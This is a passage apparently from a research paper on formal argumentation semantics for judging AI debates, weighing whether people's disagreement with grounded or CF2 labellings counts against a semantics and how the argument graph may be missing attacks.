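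Prior belief improved these predictions, as accuracy fell to 74.75% when the formula started from a neutral 0.5 instead of a model's direct estimate. When the direct estimate had at least 80% confidence, the formula corrected 25 errors but introduced 33. A judge who overrides a label that is correct given the record misjudges the record, but the judge's conclusion may still be true.

### Whether disagreement counts against a semantics

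Rahwan and colleagues think researchers should consider how people reason, because experiments can show whether other people share the intuitions researchers use to choose a semantics. Cramer and van der Torre go further and treat the success of CF2 as a reason to doubt the principles of admissibility, defence and reinstatement. They look for other principles that fit people's judgements better.

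One of these is that if every extension attacks an argument, deleting that argument should not change the extensions. Cramer and van der Torre reason that no rational person would raise such an argument in a debate. In an AI debate, however, a losing debater may raise one because it has no better argument.

On the normative view, a semantics specifies what people should accept, so their mistakes don't refute it. Most adults fail Peter Wason's well-known logic puzzle, which asks them to check whether an "if–then" rule holds, but few logicians would change the meaning of "if" because of that. *GRASP* takes a similar view of its own scores, which don't correlate with how convincing people find an argument. It explains that surviving attacks differs from persuading people.

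Whether disagreement with people counts against a rule depends on what the adjudicator wants from it. It does count if the rule is meant to predict how a human judge will reward debaters. If the rule is meant to certify proofs, it doesn't matter that most students accept a claim whose defenders contradict one another, because the grounded labelling is cautious by design. The experiments also don't identify a single human standard, since 22 of the 49 coherent participants in the 2019 study were about as cautious as grounded semantics.

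Disagreement can still reveal that the graph is missing something. The students rejected an objection that three conflicting sources had attacked. Rejecting it can be right if the sources err independently, as in the dispute over floating conclusions, but the arrows don't show whether their errors are independent. So when people keep accepting a proof that the semantics rejects, the adjudicator should first ask them which attack they think fails. If they answer that step 4 never uses step 5, the graph lacks the argument $f$, and adding it changes the label of $r$ to in.
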